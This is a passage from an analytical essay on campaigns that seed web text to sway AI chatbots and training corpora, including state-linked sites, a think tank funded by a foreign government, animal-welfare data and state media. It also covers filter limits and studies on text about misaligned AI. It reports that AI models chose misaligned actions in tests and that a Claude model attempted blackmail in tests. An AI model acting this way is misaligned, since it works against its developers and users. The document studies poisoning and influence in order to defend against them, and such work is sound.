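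Clock Tower X took a more methodical approach to writing. Axios' *Trump alum helps Israel mount AI influence campaign* reports that its partner Market Brew, a search-modeling company, built a simulated AI platform and tested which pages the platform would use. The team concluded that AI systems favour text with solid sources, a factual tone and tight organization, which is also what a serious magazine editor would advise. Quality classifiers push seeders toward similar writing, although Market Brew studied which pages a chatbot looks up, not which ones enter a corpus. The team has published no data, and its simulation may not behave like the commercial systems.

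The Hanover Institute used a similar method but worked faster. Nearly every headline is a question that someone might type into a chatbot, and the reports contain footnotes, graphs and references. They are not copies, but they repeat the same sources and phrases. The Guardian found a single 2022 study of Facebook comments cited 454 times across 88 reports. The phrase "a party to the events" appeared in 55 reports.

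A language model probably wrote most of the site's reports. In Responsible Statecraft's *Israel creates fake think tank in likely attempt to dupe AI chatbots* (2026), the detection program GPTZero flagged 11 of 12 randomly chosen articles as machine-written with high confidence, and the last with moderate confidence. 404 Media ran three articles through another program, Pangram, which rated everything except the bibliographies as machine-written. Such programs make mistakes, but these two gave similar results, and the site published 73 reports in two days.

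Some of the institute's work is original in a stronger sense. The Hanover Institute's *We Read the 36 Most-Watched Israel-Gaza Explainers* (2026) covers the 36 videos with English captions among the 40 most-viewed results of YouTube searches that used neutral questions. A language model read each transcript for contested claims stated as fact. It flagged 72, and a stricter check reduced them to 50, of which 30 matched a Palestinian account of events and 19 an Israeli one. The report explains its method and lists its limitations. Journalists and academics often link to studies like this, and a curator comparing it with a small university centre's work would find few obvious differences.

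The study is inconsistent about what counts as a contested question. It defines contested questions as matters such as apartheid, colonialism, who started the conflict and what Hamas is, but its examples of verdicts on the Palestinian side include a statement by The Guardian about the number of people killed in Gaza, which is on none of those subjects. Counting casualty figures as contested verdicts makes ordinary reporting look partisan.

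The texts from CaML and Sentient Futures are also machine-written, but people supply the ideas. The software varies the setting, species and structure of each piece and removes habits that give away AI prose. It then scores the piece by how strongly it activates a compassion-related pattern inside a small Meta model. So these texts are new, and their makers selected them partly for their expected effect on a machine.

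### Naming the sponsor

Both campaigns for Israel name their sponsor. An Allyvia article that Clock Tower X filed with the Justice Department ends with a notice that the firm distributes it "on behalf of the State of Israel". The Washington Examiner's *Israel funds front websites in attempt to push ChatGPT* found such notices on all 11 sites it identified. Parscale told the paper that it had uncovered nothing, since the filings are public.

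The Hanover Institute discloses more in some ways. At first glance its name and layout suggest an ordinary American think tank, but a notice at the bottom of each page tells readers who paid. The institute says that because of its government funding it does not call itself "independent, nonpartisan or neutral". Piro files copies of the reports with the U.S. Department of Justice, whose register shows new ones as late as 4 September. But no individual author signs the reports, so readers have no researcher to question. The institute says that findings should be judged on their sources and that the subject attracts harassment. The Guardian also found no legal entity, address or staff behind the name.

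The law explains part of this openness. The Foreign Agents Registration Act requires people who do public relations or political work in the United States for a foreign government to register, file copies of what they distribute and label it. The act does not apply to what the American government publishes abroad, and a network run from another country can ignore it. Differences in disclosure between these campaigns are therefore weak evidence of how candid each sponsor would choose to be.

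The Pentagon-linked sites disclose less about who is behind them than their predecessors, which named the Central Command. The new Arabic and Farsi sites, Al-Fassel and Pishtaz News, say only that an international media organization produces them with money from the US government's budget, and their social media profiles omit even that. Meta flagged several of the network's advertisements for running without a required disclaimer. Across the network, DiResta found one user who correctly identified the American funding. Others guessed Israel or supporters of a local government.

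Neither the Pravda network nor the Burke Institute names a Russian sponsor. CaML, Sentient Futures and Silverbook are open about who they are and what they want to change, which is more than most advertisers disclose. Disclosure is harder to judge for Piro's commercial clients. It is obvious who is behind a brand's own page, but a discussion thread or comparison site that an agency has "strengthened" may not mention the client's role.

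### Accuracy

Accuracy does not clearly separate the campaigns. DiResta checked 42 Entorno Diario articles by hand, with help from two language models, and found a single major factual error, a confusion of two criminal groups with similar names. The site had promoted these articles, so they may have been written more carefully than the rest. The slant came from selection. About 70 percent of the recovered articles mentioned China, and none seemed to show it favourably. One article connected two true facts, the murder of a woman in Bogotá and a Chinese company's delay in building a hospital, because the ambulance had to take her to a hospital farther away.

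The Hanover Institute's reports work in a similar way. *Is Israel Committing War Crimes in Gaza?* (2026) begins by stating that no court has entered a verdict and that there have been "zero trials and zero convictions". The statement is correct, and the report later discusses the arrest warrants. But this opening leads the reader to think first about the lack of a verdict, and international courts often take years to reach one. The Guardian found the same point in 20 of the 124 reports. Some reports also contradict the sponsor. One calls foreign funding of universities a weak explanation for antisemitic incidents, although Israel's prime minister has promoted that explanation.

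Clock Tower X says that it corrects false claims, and much of its material concerns trade, technology and other subjects where the facts are easy to source. It also publishes highly contested claims, including one that most journalists in Gaza had links to terrorist organizations. No one seems to have checked a sample of its articles as DiResta did for Entorno Diario. The articles that the Burke Institute took were probably sound, but the names on them were false.

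The same question applies to the campaigns for animals. Their essays and stories are advocacy or fiction, so factual accuracy matters less. But for a related experiment, CaML generated documents in the style of institutional reports, and these consistently described concern for animals as improving results, including efficiency. Brazilek and Tidmarsh acknowledge in *Alignment midtraining for animals* (2026) that compassion and efficiency sometimes conflict. A model that learned only from these documents would get a one-sided picture, just as it would from a year of Entorno Diario.

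### Whether the campaigns changed what chatbots say

The best-known dispute is about the Pravda network. In March 2025 NewsGuard, a company that tracks false claims, reported that chatbots repeated the network's claims in 33 percent of answers to relevant questions. *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, published in the Harvard Kennedy School Misinformation Review, describes a test run a month later, in which four chatbots were asked 13 questions from Manchester and Bern, in four separate sessions per chatbot in each city. Of the 416 answers, only 5 percent supported a false claim, and 8 percent cited a Pravda site.

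They criticise NewsGuard for not publishing all its questions, for choosing obscure ones meant to get around safeguards, and for counting answers that flagged a claim as false along with those that endorsed it. These differences in method could easily produce a gap of this size. Their own figure is also uncertain, because the 416 answers come from just 13 questions, and another 13 might have given a different result. Neither percentage measures how often an ordinary user would see a Pravda claim.

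All 34 citations behind the 8 percent came from ten questions about narrow details that few other outlets had covered. Four of these 34 answers used the site to support a false claim. The other three questions concerned widely debunked claims, and none of the 96 answers to them cited a Pravda site. The researchers conclude that the cause is a "data void", a subject on which reputable sources have published little, and that deliberate seeding explains little of the pattern.

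The evidence does not separate the two explanations so clearly. A seeder with limited means would do best to write about subjects that nobody else covers, and the result would look the same. The researchers note that someone can create a data void on purpose. Their findings do count against the idea that flooding the web with text can change chatbots' answers on subjects that many others have written about. They tested models from spring 2025 that could search the web, so the results provide little evidence about pretraining.

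Reports on Clock Tower X conflict more sharply. Parscale's team told Axios that popular AI systems were using its sites, but declined to provide data. When Axios asked ChatGPT about Israel and Hamas using wording from one of the sites, the answer cited none of them. The Washington Examiner could not get ChatGPT, Gemini or Claude to cite the network either. But a July 2026 Drop Site News investigation, as summarized by Responsible Statecraft, found that several chatbots, particularly Microsoft Copilot and Google Gemini, had been trained on the sites, and that others often cited them without mentioning the sponsor.

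These findings may all be right. Drop Site tested after the sites had been online longer, and it looked at training data as well as answers. Also, a few failed searches don't rule out success on other questions. Still, a chatbot that repeats a site's argument may have learned it from the many other people who make it. Showing that a model learned it from Clock Tower X would require something like DFRLab's recitation test, or a claim that appears nowhere else.

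Chatbots were citing the Hanover Institute within days. Politico found that ChatGPT did so in reply to neutral questions. When the Jerusalem Post asked whether the Israeli army was the world's most moral, Perplexity, an AI search service, relied heavily on the institute, which has a report with almost that title. Claude and Gemini did not cite the institute, and Grok used no sources. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1659* (2026) records the ChatGPT and Perplexity cases. These citations must have come from web search, because the reports were too new to be in any pretraining corpus. They show successful GEO, but not whether corpus seeding will follow.

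Only CaML has published a controlled test of training. Brazilek and Tidmarsh trained a small Meta model on about 3,000 synthetic documents and tested it with 26 questions about the treatment of animals. It scored 77 percent, compared with 40 percent for a version trained on questions and answers with similar content. The comparison favours the documents because they contained about 27 times as much relevant text. The advantage also disappeared after further training on 5,000 unrelated examples, far fewer than a commercial developer would use. Training a model directly on such text can therefore change its answers, but the change may not last through later training.

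### How close they come to ordinary advocacy

None of these campaigns fully matches honest persuasion. The two for Israel come close on original writing and disclosure, but have too few readers and freely given links. The Hanover Institute's own studies resemble what a small research group might publish. The Pentagon-linked sites come close on factual accuracy and reached a large audience, but they paid for that audience and tell readers little about who is behind them. The open campaigns for animals and friendly AI are the most candid about their aims, but they don't try to reach people who might argue with them. The Burke Institute and the Pravda network fall short on nearly every measure.

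Links and readers are what these campaigns most often lack, and open pipelines hardly check for either. Most sponsors may not have tried very hard to earn them. This weakens the convergence argument as a description of current campaigns, but less so as a forecast of what seeders would do if curators began to reward text for having an audience.

The way campaigns come to light is also a reason to expect this result, whatever seeders are doing. Reporters found the campaigns for Israel through legally required filings. OpenAI found the Burke Institute's promoters because they used ChatGPT, and DiResta traced the Pentagon-linked sites through shared code and advertising records. The people running the other campaigns announced them. A domestic company that quietly paid for good research, and attracted real readers with it, might leave none of these traces, and a reporter who did find it would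 have little to write about.

Suppose half of 100 campaigns have converged, and reporters discover 40 percent of the crude ones but only 2 percent of the converged ones. They would know of 20 crude campaigns and one converged campaign, and might reasonably but wrongly conclude that convergence is rare. These numbers are invented, and the example cannot show that hidden campaigns exist. But Cowen's columns are at least one case of original, signed and widely read text written partly to influence models, and people know this only because Cowen told them.

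| Campaign | Freely given links | Readers | Original writing | Sponsor named | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pravda network | Probably some, of unclear origin | Unclear | Mostly republished | No | Repeated false claims |
| International Burke Institute | A few interviews and conference appearances | Few views of most posts, but 10,000 to 20,000 followers per Telegram channel | 34 of 36 articles belonged to others | No | False authors on real articles |
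| Pentagon-linked news sites | A few dozen outside accounts on X | Over 67 million views, apparently bought | Mixed, with much wire copy on one site | The US government, but no agency | One major error in 42 articles, with a strong slant |
| Clock Tower X | No public evidence | A few hundred visitors a month for most sites | Apparently yes | Yes, in footers and a public register | Not checked systematically, some contested claims |
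| Hanover Institute | Mainly critical press coverage | No public figures | New but repetitive, mostly machine-written, with some studies of its own | Yes, on the site and in a public register, but no authors | Real sources, selective framing |
| CaML and Sentient Futures | Not needed for direct delivery | Not needed for direct delivery | New, machine-written from people's ideas | Yes | Advocacy and fiction |
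| Silverbook's novels | No public evidence | Too many books for most readers | New, machine-written | Yes | Fiction |
| Piro's service for brands | Depends on the client | Depends on the client | Depends on the client | Clients not public | No public evidence |

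## How ordinary media shapes models without any campaign

There is little proof that any recent campaign has changed a commercial model through its training data. The evidence is stronger for text that people published only for human readers. A developer who wanted to keep all influence out of a model would have to deal with this text too.

### Scripted news in Chinese web text

*State media control influences large language models* (Waight, Yang and colleagues, *Nature*, May 2026) reports six studies, most of them about China. The researchers first collected what they call state-coordinated media. It consists of 530,694 articles from both party and commercial newspapers, published from 2012 to 2022, that earlier research had traced to central government scripts, and 198,872 articles from Xuexi Qiangguo, an app that teaches the ideas of China's leader, Xi Jinping.

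In study 1 they looked for this material in CulturaX, an open training corpus derived from Common Crawl that has 189 million Chinese documents. They compared five-word sequences and counted a match when two documents scored at least 0.2 on a similarity scale from 0 to 1. Two research assistants read sampled pairs scoring just above that threshold, between 0.2 and 0.3, and judged 86 and 95 percent of them to involve copying.

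About 3.1 million documents, or 1.64 percent of the Chinese text, matched state text. Among documents that mentioned political leaders or institutions, the share ranged from 3 to 24 percent, depending on the keyword. Documents about soccer or the weather matched at about the overall rate. The matches outnumber pages from Chinese Wikipedia's own site by 41 to 1. The ratio fell to 12 to 1 when the researchers searched for Wikipedia's text the same way they had searched for state text. This second comparison is fairer because it includes copies of Wikipedia's text on other sites.

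Only 12.2 percent of the matches came from a known government or news site, compared with 7.6 percent of all the Chinese documents. The first figure is probably a little low, since the list of sites was incomplete. The ten addresses with the most matches included a biotechnology company, a machine manufacturer and a site for reading fiction. Some sites repost news, and official phrases also spread into other people's writing. A blocklist of official sites would therefore miss most of this material. Duplicates were removed from CulturaX before its release, but these documents remained because most share only passages with a state article.

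### From the corpus to the answers

Commercial developers may not use the same text as CulturaX, so in Study 2 Waight and colleagues tested what commercial models had memorized. They chose 1,000 twenty-word phrases typical of state-coordinated articles, gave the models the first ten words of each, and checked whether they completed the phrase almost exactly. Five models from OpenAI and Anthropic did so for 3 to almost 10 percent of the phrases, at least as often as for common phrases from the rest of the Chinese web. Many of these phrases are slogans that officials repeat constantly, so the models could have learned them almost anywhere. But the models could also complete some random passages from widely reprinted scripts, which suggests the developers had trained on whole articles.

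Study 3 is the only one that changed the training text and observed the result. The researchers took Llama 2 13B, a Meta model that had seen very little Chinese, and continued its training on one of three sets of Chinese documents:

- scripted news articles
- other state-controlled news that the government had not scripted, matched to the scripted articles by topic, year and length
- general web pages from CulturaX, with the state-coordinated matches taken out

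Each version then received the same instruction training in English and answered 144 questions about China. GPT-4o judged whether the new version's answer or the original model's was more favourable to the Chinese government. If the extra training had no effect, each would win about half the time. After training on just 6,400 scripted articles, the new version won almost 80 percent of the comparisons. The other two sets also made the answers more favourable, but by less.

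One question was whether China is an autocracy. The original model and the version trained on general web pages both answered yes. The version trained on unscripted news answered no and described a hybrid system. The version trained on scripted news answered that China is a democracy.

This establishes cause and effect for one small model under conditions that favour a large effect. Llama 2's training data included little other Chinese text, and the new documents came last, when they tend to have the most influence. A commercial model trained on the same articles among trillions of other words may change much less.

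Studies 4 and 5 looked for signs of the effect in commercial models. A model that answers in Chinese draws more on Chinese training text, so it should describe China's government more favourably in Chinese than in English. Nine research assistants compared pairs of answers from GPT-3.5 after the researchers had translated both into the same language. They picked the answer to the question asked in Chinese as more favourable 75.3 percent of the time when the subject was China, and 52.8 percent of the time otherwise. With an AI model as the judge, the figure was 73 percent for GPT-3.5 and 84 percent for the larger GPT-4o, and 69 percent for a smaller Claude model and 88 percent for a larger one. Study 5 found the same pattern with questions that real users had asked about Xi Jinping or the Communist Party.

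In these audits, the language of the question caused the difference, because nothing else about the question changed. The audits cannot show why. People who write in Chinese may think better of China's government, or censors may have deleted criticism of it.

Study 6 extended the comparison to 37 countries, each home to at least 70 percent of the speakers of its national language. Where the press was less free, models were more favourable to the government in the national language than in English. This is only a correlation, and countries without a free press differ from others in many ways. The pattern did not appear when the questions were about the United States or China, so it does not just reflect a generally warmer tone in some languages. The researchers also repeated studies 2, 4 and 6 on the newest models available at publication and found the same patterns.

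Public opinion is the hardest alternative explanation to rule out. *Geopolitical Divisions Across Languages in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that three models' answers about the war in Ukraine vary with the language of the question, in line with opinion polls, UN votes and aid to Ukraine. State media could produce that pattern, but so could ordinary people writing what they think. The study did not trace any answers to training text.

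Waight and colleagues accept that none of their six studies is decisive alone, but argue that state media control best explains the results of all six. They also believe the influence has so far been "indirect and unintentional". The Chinese government meant to influence people but was probably not thinking of language models, so this does not meet the definition of corpus seeding. Yet 3.1 million documents is many times the roughly 40,000 pages that DFRLab found from the English-language Pravda site, so a curator who worried only about seeders would overlook the larger influence.

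### State media in other languages

In October, Li, Haider and colleagues (2026) published a much wider count in *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries*. They searched FineWeb and FineWeb-2, two open corpora built from Common Crawl, for the web addresses of outlets in a database of state media, and found 118 million articles in 114 languages. The database covers both government-controlled outlets, such as RT, and editorially independent public broadcasters, such as the BBC.

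| Language | Share of web pages from state media | Part of that share from controlled outlets |
|---|---|---|
| Uyghur | 17.8% | 58.5% |
| Belarusian | 7.8% | 59.9% |
| Norwegian (Nynorsk) | 7.7% | 0% |
| Serbian (Latin script) | 7.0% | 95.5% |
| Hausa | 7.0% | 2.7% |
| Khmer | 6.8% | 85.1% |
| Scottish Gaelic | 6.4% | 0% |
| Arabic | 5.3% | 83.3% |

State media makes up only 1.0 percent of Russian pages and 0.2 percent of Chinese ones, because so much other text exists in those languages. The Chinese figure is below the 1.64 percent in CulturaX partly because Li and colleagues counted only pages on the outlets' own sites, not copies elsewhere. In a small language, a model has fewer other sources to learn from. A curator who removed all state media from the Uyghur corpus would lose more than a sixth of it, and the same rule would remove public broadcasting in Scottish Gaelic.

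In English, state media has never made up more than about 0.6 percent of pages, but the share of those pages from controlled outlets rose from 39 percent in 2013 to 93 percent in 2025. Some of the rise depends on how the database classifies outlets. In 2025, for example, it reclassified the American agency that runs Voice of America from independent to controlled. With the 2022 labels, the share rises from 33 to 82 percent. A jump in 2016 came from more controlled pages. The steep climb since late 2024 came mainly from independent publishers telling crawlers not to collect their pages, presumably to protect their work, which left controlled outlets with a larger share of the state media text available for training models.

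### Writing about AI

Ordinary text may also teach models how an AI behaves. Alexander Turner, a researcher at Google DeepMind, argued in *Self-fulfilling misalignment data might be poisoning our AI* that a model that learns to predict blog posts about AIs with bad goals may become more likely to adopt such goals. In Transformer's *Why AI reading science fiction could be a problem*, he called the idea "pretty hypothetical" but thought the mechanism was probably real.

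Tice, Radmard and colleagues tested this effect in *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) by training language models from scratch. Each had 6.9 billion parameters and was trained on about 550 billion tokens, the word fragments that models process. The models differed mainly in their training text about AI. One was trained on the normal mix of web text. For another, the researchers used a blocklist to remove most text about AI, along with hostile depictions of other intelligent non-human beings, and filled the gap with more of the remaining text. Two others were trained on the normal mix plus about 1 percent machine-written documents, including news stories, research papers and science fiction, in which an AI faces a temptation. The AI gives in to it in one model's documents and behaves well in the other's.

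The researchers then described situations to each model and asked it to choose between two actions, one of them misaligned, meaning contrary to what its developers or users would want. One group of questions came from articles about AI safety, and the machine-written documents covered the same situations. A second group came from a textbook and had no matching documents.

| What the model read about AI | Misaligned choices, article questions | Misaligned choices, textbook questions |
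|---|---|---|
| Normal web text | 45% | 40% |
| Almost nothing | 31% | 22% |
| Normal text plus documents about misbehaving AI | 51% | 40% |
| Normal text plus documents about well-behaved AI | 9% | 6% |

The gap between the first two rows shows the effect of existing text, such as novels, journalism and sincere warnings from safety researchers. Presumably few of these writers meant to make a model worse. The last row shows the effect of text written to change a model. A researcher who explains how an AI might deceive its overseers and a storyteller whose AI refuses to do so both supply examples of AI behavior, and training processes both the same way, whatever the writer intended. Some of the experiments even used stories from Silverbook's project, a real effort to seed training data.

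Adding deliberate text was far more efficient than filtering. The blocklist removed about 50 billion tokens and reduced misaligned choices on the article questions by 14 percentage points, while adding 5.5 billion tokens of positive documents reduced them by 36 points. This comparison favours the added documents, because their makers built them around the situations in those questions, while much of the removed text probably mentioned AI only in passing. But the added documents also had a larger effect on the textbook questions, reducing misaligned choices by 34 points, compared with 18 for the blocklist.

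The case against sincere warnings is weaker than the first two rows suggest. The extra documents about misbehaving AI had no effect on the textbook questions. After all the models received the same later training in following instructions and avoiding harm, the model trained on those documents made fewer misaligned choices than the one trained on normal web text. Tice and colleagues suggest that early examples of bad behavior may make it easier to train away. The benefit of positive documents lasted better. When prompted to be helpful, harmless and honest, the model trained on positive documents chose the misaligned action 9 percent of the time, compared with 34 percent for the one trained on normal text.

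These models were small, the researchers trained each version only once, and the test had models choose between two written options rather than act. For *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?*, published in March 2026, OpenAI gave 230,000 of the same documents to a model about the size of its o4-mini and then trained the model to reason. On the original questions, positive documents still led to better choices than negative ones, though the gap was smaller. In realistic conversations and tasks, neither kind was consistently better, and negative documents sometimes led to better behavior. OpenAI added the documents only after pretraining, so the result does not rule out a stronger effect from text that a model reads throughout pretraining.

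According to The Next Web (2026), Anthropic blames internet text that portrays AI as evil for its Claude model's attempts at blackmail in tests. The AI Futures Project, whose scenario *AI 2027* Tice and colleagues used for one of their test situations, disagrees. In *We aren't worried about misalignment as self-fulfilling prophecy*, the group replies that its own writing is a tiny share of the text models learn from and that later training matters more. Both could be right, since thousands of stories together could have an effect that no single story has.

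### Whether unavoidable influence excuses deliberate influence

These experiments make it hard to say what an uninfluenced model would be. The influence of a set of documents on a model's answer to some question is the difference between the answer it gives after training on a corpus that includes them and the answer it would give if the curator had left them out. This defines influence only by comparing one corpus with another. No corpus produces an uninfluenced answer, because a model trained on nothing has no answer to give. Leaving text out doesn't avoid influence either, since the model trained on almost no text about AI also changed its choices.

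Measuring bias raises the same difficulty. Li and colleagues tested whether looking up state media made models less accurate about territorial disputes, and they used Wikipedia's account of who owns each territory as the correct answer. That is a sensible standard, but Wikipedia's editors wrote it, and a government that disputes it would call it biased.

The fact that ordinary media inevitably influences models does not make deliberate influence acceptable. Under the definition, total influence cannot be zero, but a curator can eliminate one campaign's influence by finding and removing its documents. Courts likewise forbid lobbying jurors, even though every juror arrives with opinions. Still, because some influence is unavoidable, critics of seeding have to object to more than the influence itself, such as deception, a hidden sponsor or a disproportionate effect.

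Seeders have a stronger defence if they argue that they are correcting an imbalance than if they appeal to inevitability. Someone who writes independent journalism in Uyghur partly so that models will learn from it would make the corpus more varied. But almost every seeder can claim to be correcting an imbalance. Piro's reports for the Israeli government and the animal-welfare groups' stories are both meant to correct what their sponsors see as a slant. To decide between such claims, a curator needs a view of what a balanced corpus would contain, which can't be worked out by counting pages.

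### Whether coordination matters in itself

Disproportion may be easier to judge when many outlets publish text from one source. In study 3, scripted articles shifted the model more than other state-controlled news about the same topics. The scripted articles repeated the same wording and, since officials had written them, probably also praised the government more. Either difference, or another, could explain the larger shift, so the result doesn't show that coordination itself makes text more powerful.

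Waight and colleagues expect an institution to have most influence when it publishes a great deal, phrases its key ideas consistently, and uses a language that few other countries share and that is scarce in training data. To test the effect of wording alone, someone could rewrite the scripted articles in many styles, keep their claims and praise, and repeat the training. If the effect on the model shrank, a seeder who hired a thousand writers to avoid duplicate removal would lose some influence by giving up the repetition; otherwise, the seeder would lose only the money spent on writers.

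Coordination also makes agreement weaker evidence. Suppose each independent report doubles the odds that a claim is true. Ten such reports multiply the odds by 1,024, but ten articles from one script only double them. A reader who doesn't know about the script may count the articles as ten independent reports. It is unclear whether models make the same mistake, though they do memorize repeated text more readily.

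Yet plenty of coordination is harmless. Newspapers print the same agency stories, and health ministries want every clinic to publish the same vaccination schedule. Waight and colleagues looked at vaccination schedules from more than 59 countries and found signs that this official information shapes models' answers too, which should help parents who ask a chatbot when a child's next injection is due. Health ministries publish their schedules openly and doctors can criticise them, whereas the Chinese scripts appeared under the names of many newspapers while censors limited replies.

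Curators can search for coordination of the Chinese kind because it leaves shared wording in the text. Waight and colleagues started with articles they knew the state had scripted or selected, and found the same wording in millions of web documents, most of them outside known government and news sites. Such a search would find much less if a ministry or public relations firm sent out only the argument and let each editor put it in their own words.

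## What a filter removes when it cannot tell seeding from advocacy

When a campaign's documents share no wording, a curator has to judge each one by features that honest documents also have, such as style, links and crawl history. Any filter strict enough to catch most of the campaign may then remove honest documents too. A short calculation gives the smallest possible loss of honest documents.

### The limit on any filter

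Take all the documents on one subject and sort them into two groups, seeded and honest. As before, *x* is what the curator observes about a document and *f*(*x*) is its chance of removal. Let *P*(*x*) be the share of seeded documents with the marks *x*, and *Q*(*x*) the share of honest documents with the same marks. The filter catches a share Σ *P*(*x*) *f*(*x*) of the seeded documents and loses a share Σ *Q*(*x*) *f*(*x*) of the honest ones, so

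caught − lost = Σ [*P*(*x*) − *Q*(*x*)] *f*(*x*).

To make this difference as large as possible, the curator should remove every document whose marks are more common in the seeded group and keep all the others. The difference then equals the sum of *P*(*x*) − *Q*(*x*) over the marks where *P*(*x*) is larger. That sum is the total variation distance between the groups, written *D* here. No filter can exceed it, so

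lost ≥ caught − *D*.

*D* is the share of seeded documents you would have to replace to give the seeded group the same mix of marks as the honest group.

Suppose, for example, that the curator sees only how many links a page has.

| Links to the page | Seeded documents | Honest documents |
|---|---|---|
| Few | 40% | 20% |
| Some | 40% | 40% |
| Many | 20% | 40% |

Moving 20 percent of the seeded documents from "few" to "many" would make the columns equal, so *D* is 0.2. A filter that removes every page with few links catches 40 percent of the seeded documents and loses 20 percent of the honest ones, the smallest loss the inequality allows. To catch 90 percent, it must also remove every page with some links and half of those with many. It then loses 80 percent of the honest documents, although the minimum under the inequality is 70 percent. A real filter may therefore lose more honest documents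 than the minimum.

Most work on this limit concerns the detection of AI-written text. *Can AI-Generated Text be Reliably Detected?* (Sadasivan et al., 2023) uses the limit to argue that detection gets harder as machine prose comes to resemble human prose, and proves that a detector can reach it for some pairs of groups. *Who Wrote This?* (Schnell, 2026) explains that a better algorithm can approach the limit but cannot recover information that the text does not contain. The same is true of a curator's filter, however large its model.

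### A thousand seeded documents among a hundred thousand honest ones

Suppose that a subject has 1,000 seeded and 100,000 honest documents, and that the curator wants to catch 90 percent of the seeded ones.

| Distance *D* | Smallest share of honest documents lost | Honest documents lost | Honest documents lost per seeded document caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 70% | 70,000 | 78 |
| 0.5 | 40% | 40,000 | 44 |
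| 0.8 | 10% | 10,000 | 11 |
| 0.9 | 0% | 0 | 0 |

At a distance of 0.2, the curator must remove at least 70,000 honest documents to get rid of 900 seeded ones. This lowers the seeded share of the remaining text from 1 percent to 0.3 percent at best, but it also removes most of what people wrote on the subject. If a more cautious curator let the filter remove only 1 percent of the honest documents, the filter could catch at most 21 percent of the seeded ones, leaving at least 790.

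At 0.9 the inequality allows a filter that catches 900 seeded documents and removes no honest ones, but it does not guarantee that such a filter exists. Even a small error rate matters when seeded documents are rare. If the filter wrongly removes 1 percent of the honest documents, it deletes 1,000 of them, more than the seeded documents it catches. Schnell gives a similar example with student essays. If a detector correctly classifies 95 percent of machine-written essays and 95 percent of human ones, but only 1 percent of essays are machine-written, then humans wrote about 84 percent of the essays it flags.

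Nobody has measured the distance between seeded and honest text on any real subject. Garland (2026), in *AI Detectors Fail Diverse Student Populations*, describes a way to calculate a minimum for such distances. If a classifier sorts equal numbers from two groups with accuracy *a*, the distance is at least 2*a* − 1, so an accuracy of 80 percent would imply a distance of at least 0.6. Low accuracy doesn't show that the distance is small, because a better classifier might find a difference that the first one missed. Likewise, the gap between the two survival rates in Graf and colleagues' test of planted comments shows only that the distance was at least 0.017, and the filters were not designed to detect planted comments.

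Any such measurement also depends on how the curator labels the examples. Cowen's columns, for example, are both seeded text and honest persuasion, so the curator has to decide which group they belong in before measuring anything.

### Advocates bear most of the errors

A filter can remove few honest documents on average and still remove many from some authors. Garland proves that when a detector is used on student essays, the share of any group of students it wrongly accuses is at least the share of machine-written essays it catches minus the distance between the group's writing and the machine's. If a group writes much like the machine, a useful detector will therefore wrongly accuse many of its students.

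The writers in the same position here are advocates, such as charities, trade unions, think tanks and campaigning journalists. Suppose that 5,000 of the 100,000 honest documents come from them, at a distance of only 0.1 from the seeded documents, and that the other 95,000 share no marks with seeding. Applied to the advocates alone, the inequality means that a filter that catches 90 percent of the seeding must also remove at least 80 percent of their documents, or 4,000. This loss doesn't show in the distance between the seeded documents and all the honest ones, which is at least 0.95 and, taken alone, would allow a filter to catch 90 percent of the seeding without removing any honest documents. The curator would see a false positive rate of about 4 percent and might be satisfied, even though most of the advocacy on the subject had disappeared.

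A filter aimed at seeders may also remove ordinary speech. For this to happen, seeded text only has to resemble advocacy, not everything on the web, and seeders write text that looks more like advocacy as filters block easier methods.

### How new evidence changes the limit

The distance depends on what the curator can see, so a curator with more evidence may do better. Schnell points out that more evidence can never make the best possible classifier worse, since the classifier can ignore whatever is useless. Funding records are an obvious kind of evidence to add. Suppose contracts in a public register identify 600 of the 1,000 seeded documents and none of the honest ones. The distance then rises to at least 0.6, and the curator can remove those 600 without losing any honest documents.

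The curator still has to catch 300 of the other 400, or 75 percent, to reach 900 in total. If their other marks still lie at a distance of 0.2 from those of honest documents, the filter must also remove at least 55 percent of the honest documents. Records would help a great deal, but almost only with campaigns that file them.

A record is useful for filtering only if it reveals something that honest advocates do not do, such as publishing under a false name. Charities and think tanks have funders too, so a rule that removed every document with a paying sponsor would remove much honest advocacy. It would also penalize sponsors who disclose their funding.

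A curator can also learn more by judging many documents from one source together. *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection* (Chakraborty et al., 2023) shows that if two kinds of text differ at all, the distance between collections of them approaches 1 exponentially as the collections grow. According to Garland, the number of independent samples needed is on the order of 1/*D*², where *D* is the distance between the two kinds of text. At a distance of 0.2, that is about 25 documents, up to a constant factor. A curator who looks at a whole website may therefore recognize a campaign that they could not detect from any single page.

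This method works only if the curator knows that the documents share a source, and a seeder can hide the shared source by placing each article with a different outlet. The documents must also be independent of one another, because 25 pages from one template carry little more information than one page. If seeded and honest documents have exactly the same mix of marks, the curator cannot use those marks to tell them apart, however many documents there are.

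### Machine-written text and dishonest text

Removing machine-written text would catch some campaigns, since several recent ones used language models to write in bulk. Schnell distinguishes between judging that a text looks machine-made, establishing what process produced it, and certifying that a particular person wrote it. None of these establishes whether the text is honest, which depends on who is speaking and whether they deceive.

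The recent campaigns show that detecting AI-written text is different from detecting text that misrepresents its source. A perfect detector of AI-written text would flag most of the Hanover Institute's reports, even though they name the Israeli government as their sponsor. It would pass most of the Burke Institute's articles because real academics wrote them, even though the site credited them to the wrong people. It would also flag the annual report of a small charity that openly used a chatbot to draft it.

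Real detectors add further errors. Schnell describes a 2023 experiment in which Liang and colleagues tested seven detectors on 91 essays that people had written for an English test for non-native speakers. On average, the detectors wrongly flagged 61.3 percent of the essays as machine-written. Having ChatGPT enrich the vocabulary of the same essays made them look more human to the detectors, and the figure fell to 11.6 percent. The detectors relied on how predictable the wording was, and people writing in a second language often choose common words that are easy to predict.

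Those detectors are now old, and newer ones may do better. Schnell also cites Jiang and colleagues, who built detectors for essays from one standardized graduate admissions test. They reported near-perfect results and found no disadvantage for non-native writers. But they trained and tested on similar essays, whereas a web corpus contains many kinds of writing and text from many models. Even near-perfect detection would not show the curator whether a text is honest.

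### What existing filters have removed

The audits below show what happens when curators remove text based on features that harmful and harmless documents share. None of them tested a filter built to catch seeding.

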